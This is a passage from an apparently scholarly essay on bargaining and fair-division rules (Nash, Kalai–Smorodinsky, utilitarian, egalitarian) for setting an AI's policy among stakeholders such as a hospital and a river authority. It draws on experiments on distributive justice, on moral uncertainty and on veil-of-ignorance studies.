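Other respondents read a version in which the same numbers described tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested both versions with Smith's number lowered from 50 to 20.

| Description | Smith's number | Respondents | Chose equal benefits | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
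|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

When Smith's metabolism got worse, most respondents gave Smith more grapefruit to compensate, but hardly anyone did so when Smith merely liked fruit less. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) describes the general pattern. People give more of something needed to those who benefit less from each unit, but more of something enjoyed to those who benefit more. They compensate for need only up to a point. When Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, only 38% of 52 respondents chose the division that equalized benefits, which would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit.

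No bargaining rule can reproduce this pattern from the numbers alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, for instance, gives Jones 8 grapefruit in all four rows.

People can answer two problems about needs differently even when the feasible set is the same. In a second vitamin problem, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and to use it also needs half as much of another vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. The possible combinations of benefits are the same as in the first problem, but only 37% of 110 respondents now chose equal benefits, and 38% chose the outcome with the largest sum of benefits. That outcome splits the avocados evenly and gives Jones the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith. Perhaps it looks fair because it evenly divides the only thing they both want. The second problem's list of options left one out by mistake, but only 8% had chosen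 that option in the first problem.

For the grid, most people would probably see a hospital's protection from outages as a need. The chemical plant's customer, waiting for a shipment, has a weaker case. Since parties would have good reason to call everything they want a need, designers should ask each of them what happens to people when its requirement isn't met, and have someone check the answer.

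In another version of the problem, Yaari and Bar-Hillel presented the numbers as Jones's and Smith's beliefs. Jones thinks only grapefruit contain the vitamin, Smith thinks both fruits do, and nobody knows who is right. About a third of 145 respondents ignored the beliefs and gave each person half of everything. Just over half equalised the amounts that Jones and Smith each believed they were getting. Dalrymple's plan to accept a different world model from each stakeholder would raise the same disagreement about whether to take beliefs into account, because each party's gain would depend on what it believes.

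In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared Nash's product with the utilitarian sum. They asked American adults on an online work platform to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally sized groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. The second cuts it by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, and the third cuts it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product.

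Each of four groups of 102 people saw a different display. The first two columns of numbers cover scenarios where the rules disagree, and the last covers scenarios where they agree.

| Display | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the option with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Bars whose area shows the sum | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Boxes whose volume shows the product | 67% | 18% | 64% |
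| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Respondents favoured the product over the sum with every display, even when the chart drew attention to the sum. The charts seem to have helped people understand the proposals more than they pushed people towards one rule. Without a chart, more than half of the respondents failed to choose the option that was best by both rules, so that group's preference between the rules is weaker evidence.

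The study supports only part of Nash's rule. Every group's outcome was in the same unit and measured from zero, so respondents never had to decide whether units or starting points should matter. In the example about medical visits, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would also favour the third proposal. Moore and colleagues found that people preferred proposals with the largest product to those chosen by maximin and by a sum with a penalty for inequality. Respondents apparently wanted to balance the total against the outcome of the worst-off group. People can want that balance and still reject scale invariance, as the bargainers in Paris and Tokyo did.

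The choice between the two rules usually made no difference. They picked different proposals in 17% of scenarios with random numbers and in under 1% of cases from Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars.

### Language models as stand-ins

Asking language models such questions would be cheaper than asking people. Moore and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, and its answers favored the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But in the scenarios with the simplest numbers, when both rules favored the same option, GPT-4 chose that option more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

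*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models differ in how readily they endorse utilitarian actions in moral dilemmas, and that they endorse them more readily when they deliberate together (a "utilitarian boost"). A project's answer could therefore depend on which model it asked and whether it asked one model or several deliberating together.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two stated prices would match the payment that makes the person indifferent to exchanging the two items. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. A bargaining rule needs such a function from each party.

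*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares pairs of model agents with pairs of people who make risky decisions together. The agents gave less weight to their partner's preferences, compromised more readily when doing so raised their own rewards, and responded less to what their partner did. A model can help a party draft its requirements, but these results are a reason to ask the party itself which compromise it would accept.

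### What people would accept as binding

Laboratory agreements last only until the experimenter pays out, so they are weak evidence that anyone would keep to a policy for a whole summer. Refusals are a little more informative. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, 97% of pairs agreed in the symmetric round, compared with 77% to 87% in the five rounds where an equal division would have left one player worse off than no agreement. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the lower disagreement payoff refused to earn less than the other, even when the other's first offer would have left both better off. The river authority might likewise reject a policy that improves on having no AI if it thinks the hospital is getting too much.

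People may judge fairness by the procedure as well as the outcome. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi compared procedures designed so that nobody prefers another person's share with procedures that only guarantee each person a proportional share. Participants saw the first kind as fairer, although they often misstated their preferences to manipulate it.

Familiarity could also help people accept a bargaining solution as fair. *Focal points and bargaining* (1993) reports an experiment that conditioned different groups of subjects to use one of four bargaining solutions, then tested how stable the habit was over a long series of games. According to Moore and colleagues, the utilitarian solution was harder to instil than the others.

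Small stakes limit all the bargaining results. The Paris students earned about 11 euros each on top of a fixed fee, and equality became rarer as it became more expensive, so parties with more to lose will probably hold out for more. The bargaining was always between two people, so it provides no evidence on how a group would treat a single veto among thousands, or a railway company whose gain takes nothing from the others.

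The use of students is less of a problem for the general pattern, because results in Paris and Tokyo were similar and economists gave almost the same answers as the university applicants to the first vitamin problem. But the students didn't have to justify their answers to anyone, unlike an official who negotiates for a hospital and has to justify the result to patients and staff. They also didn't have to compare probabilities such as 0.999 and 0.9999, which many people find hard to tell apart.

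### A test on the project's own parties

A specification project can run its own test before choosing a rule, but it first needs cases in which the rules give clearly different results. On the original grid, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule differ by about a third of a percentage point, which few participants would notice. When policy W is added, Nash's rule selects it and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not. With W available, equal final probabilities would give (8.33, 3.33). The utilitarian rule also selects W, so the project should keep the original grid as a second case to distinguish the utilitarian rule from Nash's.

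Participants should see each outcome as a chart and in plain numbers, such as "a long outage in 9 summers out of 100". A few control questions in which one outcome is better for everybody will show whether participants understand the display.

To find out what bargainers settle on, the project can pair employees of the hospital operator and the river authority and assign their roles at random, so that some hospital employees argue for the river. People who know that the test may influence the choice of rule have a reason to answer strategically, and random roles make this harder. Each percentage point a player gains could add five percentage points to the chance of a real prize, such as a donation to a charity of their choice.

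Residents who work for neither organisation can answer the question about fairness. One group sees the basic description. A second sees the same facts, but with the river's gains in half-points. If its choices differ from the first group's, people are reacting to the size of the numbers, and the project should redesign the display. A third group sees the basic description and also reads what a failure would do to patients and fish. If that changes the choices, people want the stakes to count, and a scale-invariant rule will probably need thresholds or weights before they find it fair. With 100 residents in each group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

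For the last question, the project needs to ask the officials who would sign the agreement. It should show them each outcome next to the world without the AI and ask which ones they would sign, first when they know only their own side's result and then when they know both. It should also ask whether they would keep to the agreement in a summer when it went against them, and what would make them withdraw. There will be too few officials for statistics, but one refusal from a party with a veto can block a deal, so the officials' reasons matter more than how many accept. Before the first session, the project should publish which results would make it change the rule, so that no party can dismiss the test afterwards because it dislikes the answer.

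## Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have applied Nash's rule to *moral uncertainty*, a problem with the same mathematics but only one person. Someone making a decision may be unsure which moral theory is right, and the theories may recommend different options. The person has a *credence* in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and must combine the theories' rankings of the options into one choice.

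Suppose a single official decides how the AI runs the grid and is unsure which of two moral theories is right. On the first, only protecting people matters, so policies P, Q and R are worth 10, 6 and 0, the same as the hospital's gains. On the second, only the river's animals matter, so the policies are worth 0, 3.5 and 5.

If the official followed the theory with the higher credence, the choice could depend on how finely the theories are divided. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split equally between ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so this person would always follow egoism.

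### Expected choiceworthiness and the Nash alternative

The most popular rule is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the sum of an option's values under the different theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory:

$$p_1 u_1(a) + p_2 u_2(a) + \cdots + p_n u_n(a).$$

This rule treats moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about the weather. If the official has equal credence in both theories, the rule picks P when a point counts the same on each, and Q when a point on the second counts double. The rule therefore needs a way to convert points on one theory into points on the other, and there may be no such conversion. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of an absolutist theory that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes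 as better or worse.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) instead treat the theories as bargainers and use the weighted Nash solution, with the credences as weights. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change which option is chosen. Neither does splitting a theory into ten versions that agree about the options, because ten weights of 0.09 on the same gain have the same effect as one weight of 0.9. If the disagreement point is the world without the AI, the credence in the first theory takes the place of the hospital's weight, so Q is again chosen for credences from 0.3 to 0.6.

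Both methods require a cardinal utility from every theory, so they leave out theories that deal with risk differently, such as by looking only at the worst case.

### A theory with enormous stakes

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that a person hardly believes can determine their decision, which philosophers call *fanaticism*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any time.

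Suppose the official has 1% credence in the animal-centred theory, but one point on it counts for 1,000 points on the human-centred theory. The expected choiceworthiness of P is 9.9, that of Q is about 41 and that of R is 50, so an official who maximizes expected choiceworthiness runs R. The factor of 1,000 doesn't affect the weighted Nash solution, under which the official runs P with probability 0.975 and Q otherwise. This gives the human-centred theory 9.9 of its 10 points.

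This resistance depends on the disagreement point, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. Suppose disagreement would be a disaster for people, 2,000 points below R on the human-centred theory, but would leave the river no worse than P does. On that theory, the gain over disagreement is then 2,000 points at R and 2,010 at P, a difference of half a percent. Even a weight of 0.01 on the animals is enough to outweigh that difference, so the official runs R after all.

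Philosophers also disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of avoiding it must be either too timid about small risks or inconsistent from one choice to the next.

### Choosing a disagreement point for theories

Bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no actual outcome when it fails to produce an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore choose a disagreement point by asking which one gives sensible answers. Their candidates include the worst score each theory gives to any option, a random dictator drawn in proportion to the credences, and doing nothing.

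The first candidate can go wrong, as in their example of a grant-maker who divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor families | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

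Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but including it can change which option Nash's rule picks. Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst score in each column. With the rat experiment, that point is (−50, 0) and the rule picks the cash. Without it, the point is (10, 0) and the rule picks the disease programme. Summing scores normalised by their range produces the same switch. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt repair both rules by taking the worst scores or the ranges from the Pareto-optimal options only.

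Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different default for bargaining over money. Each theory gets a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in it, and if the theories don't reach a deal, each share goes where its theory recommends. Often no deal improves on this, so the donor splits the money. But sometimes a deal is better, as when a donor has equal credence in a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is gravely wrong. By default, half the money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above that outcome, so under Nash's rule all the money goes to nets.

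For choices that can't be split, the default becomes a lottery over which theory decides, the random-dictator baseline that Dalrymple proposed. If the donor has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, the donor would push him with probability 0.1. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest bargaining as if the lottery were real and then choosing the option that was most likely to win it.

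### One decision or several

Nash's rule can recommend different choices depending on how decisions are grouped, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a serious problem. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. Each pair of values lists the utilitarian one first.

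| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If she applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin twice, because with only two options there is no compromise to choose. Both theories then score 0 on average. If she treats the decisions as one, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and both theories score 9.

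This is the same loss as in the example of the cool and hot summers, and a credence-weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate again avoids it. Jenny can't avoid the loss by putting every decision of her life into one bargain, because nobody could work out such a bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller grouping of decisions is arbitrary.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that it needn't be. They say a person's options at any moment are the plans she can decide on then. Jenny can decide on both the killing and the donation now, so she should treat them together, but she can't decide now on a plan for the next forty years. This seems right for Jenny, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as being able to decide.

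### The verdict

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also raise an objection about compromise. Many donors who are unsure whether to fight poverty or animal suffering want to split their money between the two. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money it receives, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one of them, except in a tie. A split can be optimal under Nash's rule, but a weighted coin toss for the whole budget scores just as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these donors would be equally happy to toss a coin.

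The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, the version that sets the exchange rate between theories by equalising the spread of each theory's values. The published paper (2024) calls it an open question which of the two is better.

### The moral parliament

Their model makes one part of an older idea precise. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour a vote in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A large majority then has a reason to offer small groups a compromise, because every vote for an extreme option raises the chance that it wins.

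Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. If she followed the theory she has most credence in, she would order the pork pie, because she would enjoy it most. The dish most likely to be permissible is the linguine with clams, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none would strongly oppose.

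When chance decides a vote, the result can still be one that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate in the belief that chance will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, the theory can assume they never discover this, as real members of parliament eventually would.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* turns the idea into software. Users fill a parliament with worldviews, pick from 19 hypothetical charitable projects, and choose a rule for dividing a budget among them. Rethink Priorities tried a parliament modelled on effective altruism. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI risk. The widest spread came from Nash's rule and from letting each worldview spend its own share of the budget.

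The tool also shows a limit of scale invariance. When the team multiplied one project's estimated effect by ten, the project became a favourite under Nash's rule as well as under expected choiceworthiness. Scale invariance doesn't cover this change because it altered how one option compares with the others. An exaggerated forecast in a world model would have the same effect.

When Nash's rule was coded into the tool, its results were very sensitive to the default. The first default had each worldview spend its own share of the budget. Most worldviews had some project that suited them well, so they all preferred this default to any change and had nothing to bargain over. Using a neutral zero as the default did produce compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred to spend their own share of the budget.

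In a numerical example from one of the team, everyone's suffering matters under the first worldview, while suffering far away hardly matters under the second. The worst possible world is therefore 10,000 points below the status quo under the first worldview but only 2 points below it under the second.

| Default | Product for option X | Product for option Y | Nash's rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
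| Status quo | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Y |
| Worst possible world | 10,002 × 12 ≈ 120,000 | 10,004 × 8 ≈ 80,000 | X |

With the lower default, the worldview that cares about more people loses influence, because everything on offer looks almost equally good to it.

### From theories to parties

The same software can represent people. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues use it for six hypothetical participants, including a libertarian and a utilitarian, who divide money between health projects. The calculation is the same, so the results about units and defaults apply to safety specifications without modification. One advantage of parties over theories is that there is a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, even if it is hard to predict.

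Credences can't be used to weight stakeholders, because a credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, and a stakeholder such as the river authority isn't true or false. According to Rethink Priorities, the number of delegates can stand for how much weight a stakeholder should get, but somebody has to decide that weight first. Parties can also gain weight by registering subsidiaries unless the designers prevent it, whereas credences add up to 1 however finely someone divides the theories.

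The problem of separate decisions remains, but it needs a different reply. How much two parties can sensibly put into one bargain depends on which commitments they can enforce, not on how much one mind can plan. If the river authority can withdraw every autumn, a ten-year trade is not really an option.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt didn't need to ask whether their rule rewards exaggeration, because moral theories can't lie about their values. Parties can, and they would also see through Newberry and Ord's trick with the vote. Parties can also refuse an agreement. A river authority that gets nothing has a complaint and no reason to sign, whereas an official who maximises expected choiceworthiness and gives one theory nothing may have made a mistake but hasn't wronged the theory. The case for maximising a sum is therefore weaker between parties than within one person's moral reasoning. The objection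 to coin tosses is weaker too, because a party, unlike a theory, can have a claim to a fair chance.

Resistance to extreme stakes is the hardest property to transfer. It appeals to a morally uncertain person because the theory with the enormous stakes is probably false. The neighbours of the chemical plant also have far more at stake than the customer waiting for a shipment, but their stakes are real. A rule that ignores the size of the stakes protects the customer from a fanatic, but it also exposes the neighbours to a fatal release when the danger is real, so the designers have to find out which case they are in before they rely on it.

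## Agreeing on the rule itself

The hospital operator gains most under the utilitarian rule, followed by Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and the egalitarian rule, and the river authority ranks the four in reverse. Two parties always rank different Pareto-optimal outcomes in opposite orders, because any change from one to another that helps one party hurts the other. A vote between any two of the rules therefore ends in a tie.

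They could use one of the rules to choose among the four outcomes. The table shows how each rule would score them.

| Outcome of | Gains of A and B | Sum | Smaller fraction of largest gain | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian rule | (10, 0) | **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.36, 3.18) | 9.55 | **0.64** | 20.2 | 3.18 |
| Nash | (6, 3.5) | 9.5 | 0.60 | **21** | 3.5 |
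| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.40 | 16 | **4** |

Each rule picks its own outcome from the four, so the parties still have to agree on a rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be an exception if the parties allow lotteries over the four outcomes and recalculate the ideal point from them. The river authority's largest gain is then 4 points instead of 5, and the rule picks (6.86, 2.75).

### Choosing without knowing which party you are

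Suppose an adviser has to choose the rule before learning whether she will speak for the hospital or the river. Harsanyi argued, separately from his theorem about planners, that someone with an equal chance of being each person would choose the option with the highest average utility. P averages 5 points, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome 4.77, Q 4.75 and the egalitarian outcome 4, so the adviser picks the utilitarian rule, which selects P.

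Rawls called this device the *veil of ignorance* and drew a different conclusion. His veil hides the odds as well as the chooser's identity, and the choice binds people for life, so he thought it sensible to protect whoever ends up worst off. On the grid, this leads to the egalitarian rule if "worst off" is measured by gains, and maximin if it is measured by final probabilities.

An adviser could also accept the equal odds but be averse to risk. If she values the square root of each gain, P scores 1.58 on average and Q scores 2.16, so she chooses Q. If she values the logarithm, she follows Nash's rule, because the average logarithm is largest where the product of gains is largest.

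She probably isn't justified in curving the gains like this, because they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and on the grid they are just probabilities. With an even chance of being either party, she has a 92.5% chance under P that her own requirement is met and a 92.25% chance under Q. If that is all she cares about and she satisfies the axioms, she must prefer P. In the river-temperature example, the river authority's utility of $\sqrt{1-t}$ already reflects its dislike of gambles, so taking another root would count that dislike twice.

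She can partly reply with Sen's objection, later developed by the economist John Weymark, that such utilities may not measure well-being. A party's choices between lotteries can be represented equally well by averaging its utilities and then applying an increasing curve to the result. So she can say that P distributes well-being very unequally. But to choose Q for that reason, she has to treat luck about who she turns out to be as worse than luck about the weather, and so give up the independence axiom for the draw behind the veil.

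She could keep the axioms and still choose Q by giving the river authority's points more weight, but that requires the comparison between parties that Nash's rule was supposed to avoid. Another problem with the logarithm is that a cautious person would presumably worry about the probability she ends up with, not her gain over a world without the AI. The product of the final probabilities is larger at P than at Q.

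### What people choose behind a veil

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, asked groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before the members knew what they would earn. The groups reached agreement, as Rawls had predicted, but they preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed floor to his principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls later accepted that a principle like the groups' was reasonable, though he still preferred his own.

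Under the floor principle, the AI maximises the sum of gains, provided neither party gains less than some floor. On the grid, a floor of 0 gives the utilitarian outcome, 3.18 gives Kalai–Smorodinsky, 3.5 gives Nash and 4 gives the egalitarian outcome. The hospital and the river authority can therefore negotiate over one number between 0 and 4, which is easier to compromise on than an axiom, even though they still want opposite things.

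Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested the veil on principles for AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields of different density, with an AI assistant helping. The other three members were bots, though most participants didn't know this. The participant chose whether the AI would help the people with the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible by working in the densest ones. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

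Choosing behind the veil multiplied the odds of helping the worst-off by 9.3 in the first study, with a very wide margin of error (2.7 to 37.6), and by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest studies. The veil had no significant effect in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) overstates the result by describing the pattern as consistent across all five versions. A project that uses this method should describe its candidate rules rather than just label them.

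After the harvest, participants learned of a new field and said what they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it switched, with or without the veil. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to keep to a rule when it no longer benefits them, but the second round was hypothetical and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50.

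The participants' explanations also bear on the square root and the logarithm. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitude to risk for only 6.5%. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. Even so, most participants seem to have been doing more than protecting themselves against a bad draw.

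Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, which on the grid would be like offering only (10, 0) and (4, 4). Someone who wanted Q would have to settle for one of them. Frohlich and colleagues offered a compromise, and their groups chose it. So neither experiment shows that people behind a veil would choose the egalitarian rule over Nash's. Their choice may also depend on the system. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for a consumer product and for an AI with a public function.

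### Bargaining over rules

A hospital operator can't forget that it runs a hospital. Economists have also studied how parties who know their positions bargain over the rule. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) introduced a game in which each of two parties proposes a rule and demands what it would get under that rule. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded, and apply their rules again to what is left.

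Suppose the hospital proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 6.36 points, while the river authority proposes Nash and demands 3.5. In the next round, neither can receive more than it demanded. This lowers the hospital's largest possible gain from 10 to 6.36 and the river authority's from 5 to 3.5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives the hospital 6.14. In later rounds the hospital's demand falls to 6.06, then 6.02, and approaches 6. The river authority never has to lower its demand, because Q is still available and Nash's rule still selects it.

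The hospital therefore gains nothing by proposing Kalai–Smorodinsky against Nash. If both propose Kalai–Smorodinsky, the river authority can raise its gain from 3.18 to 3.5 by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved that only Nash's rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that when both parties propose it, neither can do better by proposing another.

The proof covers only rules that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and sensitive to risk. This excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which the hospital and the river authority respectively prefer. If the hospital could propose the utilitarian rule, it would demand 10 and the river authority would demand 3.5 in every round, so the game would never settle.

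The game can also waste gains. Suppose each party proposes the rule that favours the other. The hospital then proposes Nash and demands 6, while the river authority proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 3.18. Both demands can be met, but the river authority misses out on 0.32 points it could still have had. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) noticed that the game isn't always Pareto-optimal and fixed this without changing the game's conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed another game that leads to Nash's rule, allows every bargaining solution and works for any number of parties.

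Other games favour other rules, so these results aren't a strong argument for Nash's rule, and parties who understood this literature would argue about which game to play. The economist Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's game in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule wins, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003) gives a better-behaved version with the same winner. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's game so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem.

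Anbarci and Yi (1992) take a more conciliatory approach in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*. When two parties propose different rules, their procedure improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches the frontier. One way is to guarantee each party the smaller of the two gains proposed for it. If the hospital proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky and the river authority proposes Nash, the guarantee is (6, 3.18). Both rules then split the small remaining surplus evenly, giving (6.18, 3.34).

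This works well when the proposals are close. But suppose the hospital proposes the utilitarian rule and the river authority proposes the egalitarian one. The first guarantee is (4, 0), because the utilitarian rule gives the river authority nothing. With (4, 0) as the new disagreement point, the egalitarian rule gives (6.8, 2.8) and the utilitarian rule still gives (10, 0), so the next guarantee is (6.8, 0). The guarantees keep rising towards (10, 0), and the hospital gets everything because the utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point.

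### Rules that select themselves

It seems reasonable to ask that a rule at least choose itself when used to choose among rules. The grid's rules all pass this test too easily for it to distinguish them, but voting rules often fail it. Suppose nine residents vote on policies P, Q and R, and four rank them PQR, three RQP and two QRP. If the policy with the most first places wins, the residents get P. Another rule picks the policy that beats each of the others head to head, which is Q. Five of the nine prefer Q to P, so in a vote between the two rules, the first-place rule loses under its own procedure. Adding a third rule that would pick R splits the vote four, three and two, and the first-place rule wins.

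Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which voting rules choose themselves for any voter rankings and any rival rules. Among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships pass this test, because passing requires Arrow's independence condition and Arrow's theorem then applies. Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-selective social choice functions*, found that some other rules pass if a constitution first excludes inefficient rivals, but this requires agreement on the constitution.

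Koray's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. With fixed units and a fixed disagreement point, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules each score an outcome independently of the other outcomes on the list, so no rival rule can choose one that scores higher by that rule's own standard. Each rule is therefore consistent, but this gives the hospital no reason to accept the river authority's rule.

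Self-selection is a more useful test for a body that can vote to change its own procedures. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, calls a voting rule self-maintaining if no motion to replace it can pass under that same rule. Suppose five parties decide by majority, and each supports any future motion with probability one half, independently of the others. Each party is on the winning side about 69% of the time. If three of them vote to exclude the other two, that figure rises to 75% for the three and falls to 50% for the two outsiders, so a majority has a reason to shrink the electorate.

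Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson had earlier reached a more reassuring result, that simple majority is the only stable rule if the same rule governs ordinary decisions and amendments. But they considered only rules that count every voter equally. Gafni drops that restriction and proves that, with even odds like those above and undecided voters who may go either way, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. Votes about who counts as a party are therefore especially dangerous, and a project shouldn't let the parties decide who counts by the ordinary procedure.

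### Stopping the regress

If the parties need a rule to choose a rule, they also need a rule to choose that one, and so on without end. In practice, arguing reduces their gains, because the AI stays off while they talk. Suppose it could run for ten summers. If the hospital accepts Nash instead of Kalai–Smorodinsky, it gives up about 6% of its gain, and if the river authority makes the opposite concession, it gives up about 9%. Each would lose 10% by missing one summer, so each should prefer to concede rather than miss it. They could settle on one of the two rules by tossing a coin. The same reasoning fails for the utilitarian rule, because the river authority would gain nothing under it and so loses nothing by waiting.

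Agreeing on the rule early also helps, because the parties don't yet know which rule will favour them. Policy W, which gives the hospital 10 points and the river authority 3, would reverse each party's preference between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Suppose the parties choose a rule now and think there is a 25% chance that the verifier will certify W before the AI runs.

| Rule | Hospital's expected gain | River authority's expected gain |
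|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 7 | 3.38 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.56 | 3.28 |
| Egalitarian | 4.04 | 4.04 |

Both parties now prefer Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky, as they would for any chance of W between about 12% and 35%. Outside that range they disagree again. The uncertainty also doesn't settle the wider dispute, since the hospital still likes the utilitarian rule best and the river authority the egalitarian one. Real uncertainty about future certificates leaves the parties knowing much more than they would behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but it has the advantage that they don't have to imagine it.

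When there are many parties, they can choose the rule by vote, usually with a supermajority. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) lists three fifths, two thirds and three quarters as common thresholds, and an amendment to the US constitution needs three quarters of the states. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), such thresholds are used to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and to stop it from changing in cycles.

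They don't protect a small party. Nine hospitals could outvote one river authority to replace the egalitarian rule with Nash's, which would raise each hospital from 4 points to 9 and cut the river authority from 4 to 0.875. Some referendums also require a majority in every region. Requiring a majority on each side of the grid's dispute would protect the river authority, but only by giving it a veto. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* suggests adjusting the threshold to how much each side stands to gain or lose, which again requires comparing gains and losses between parties.

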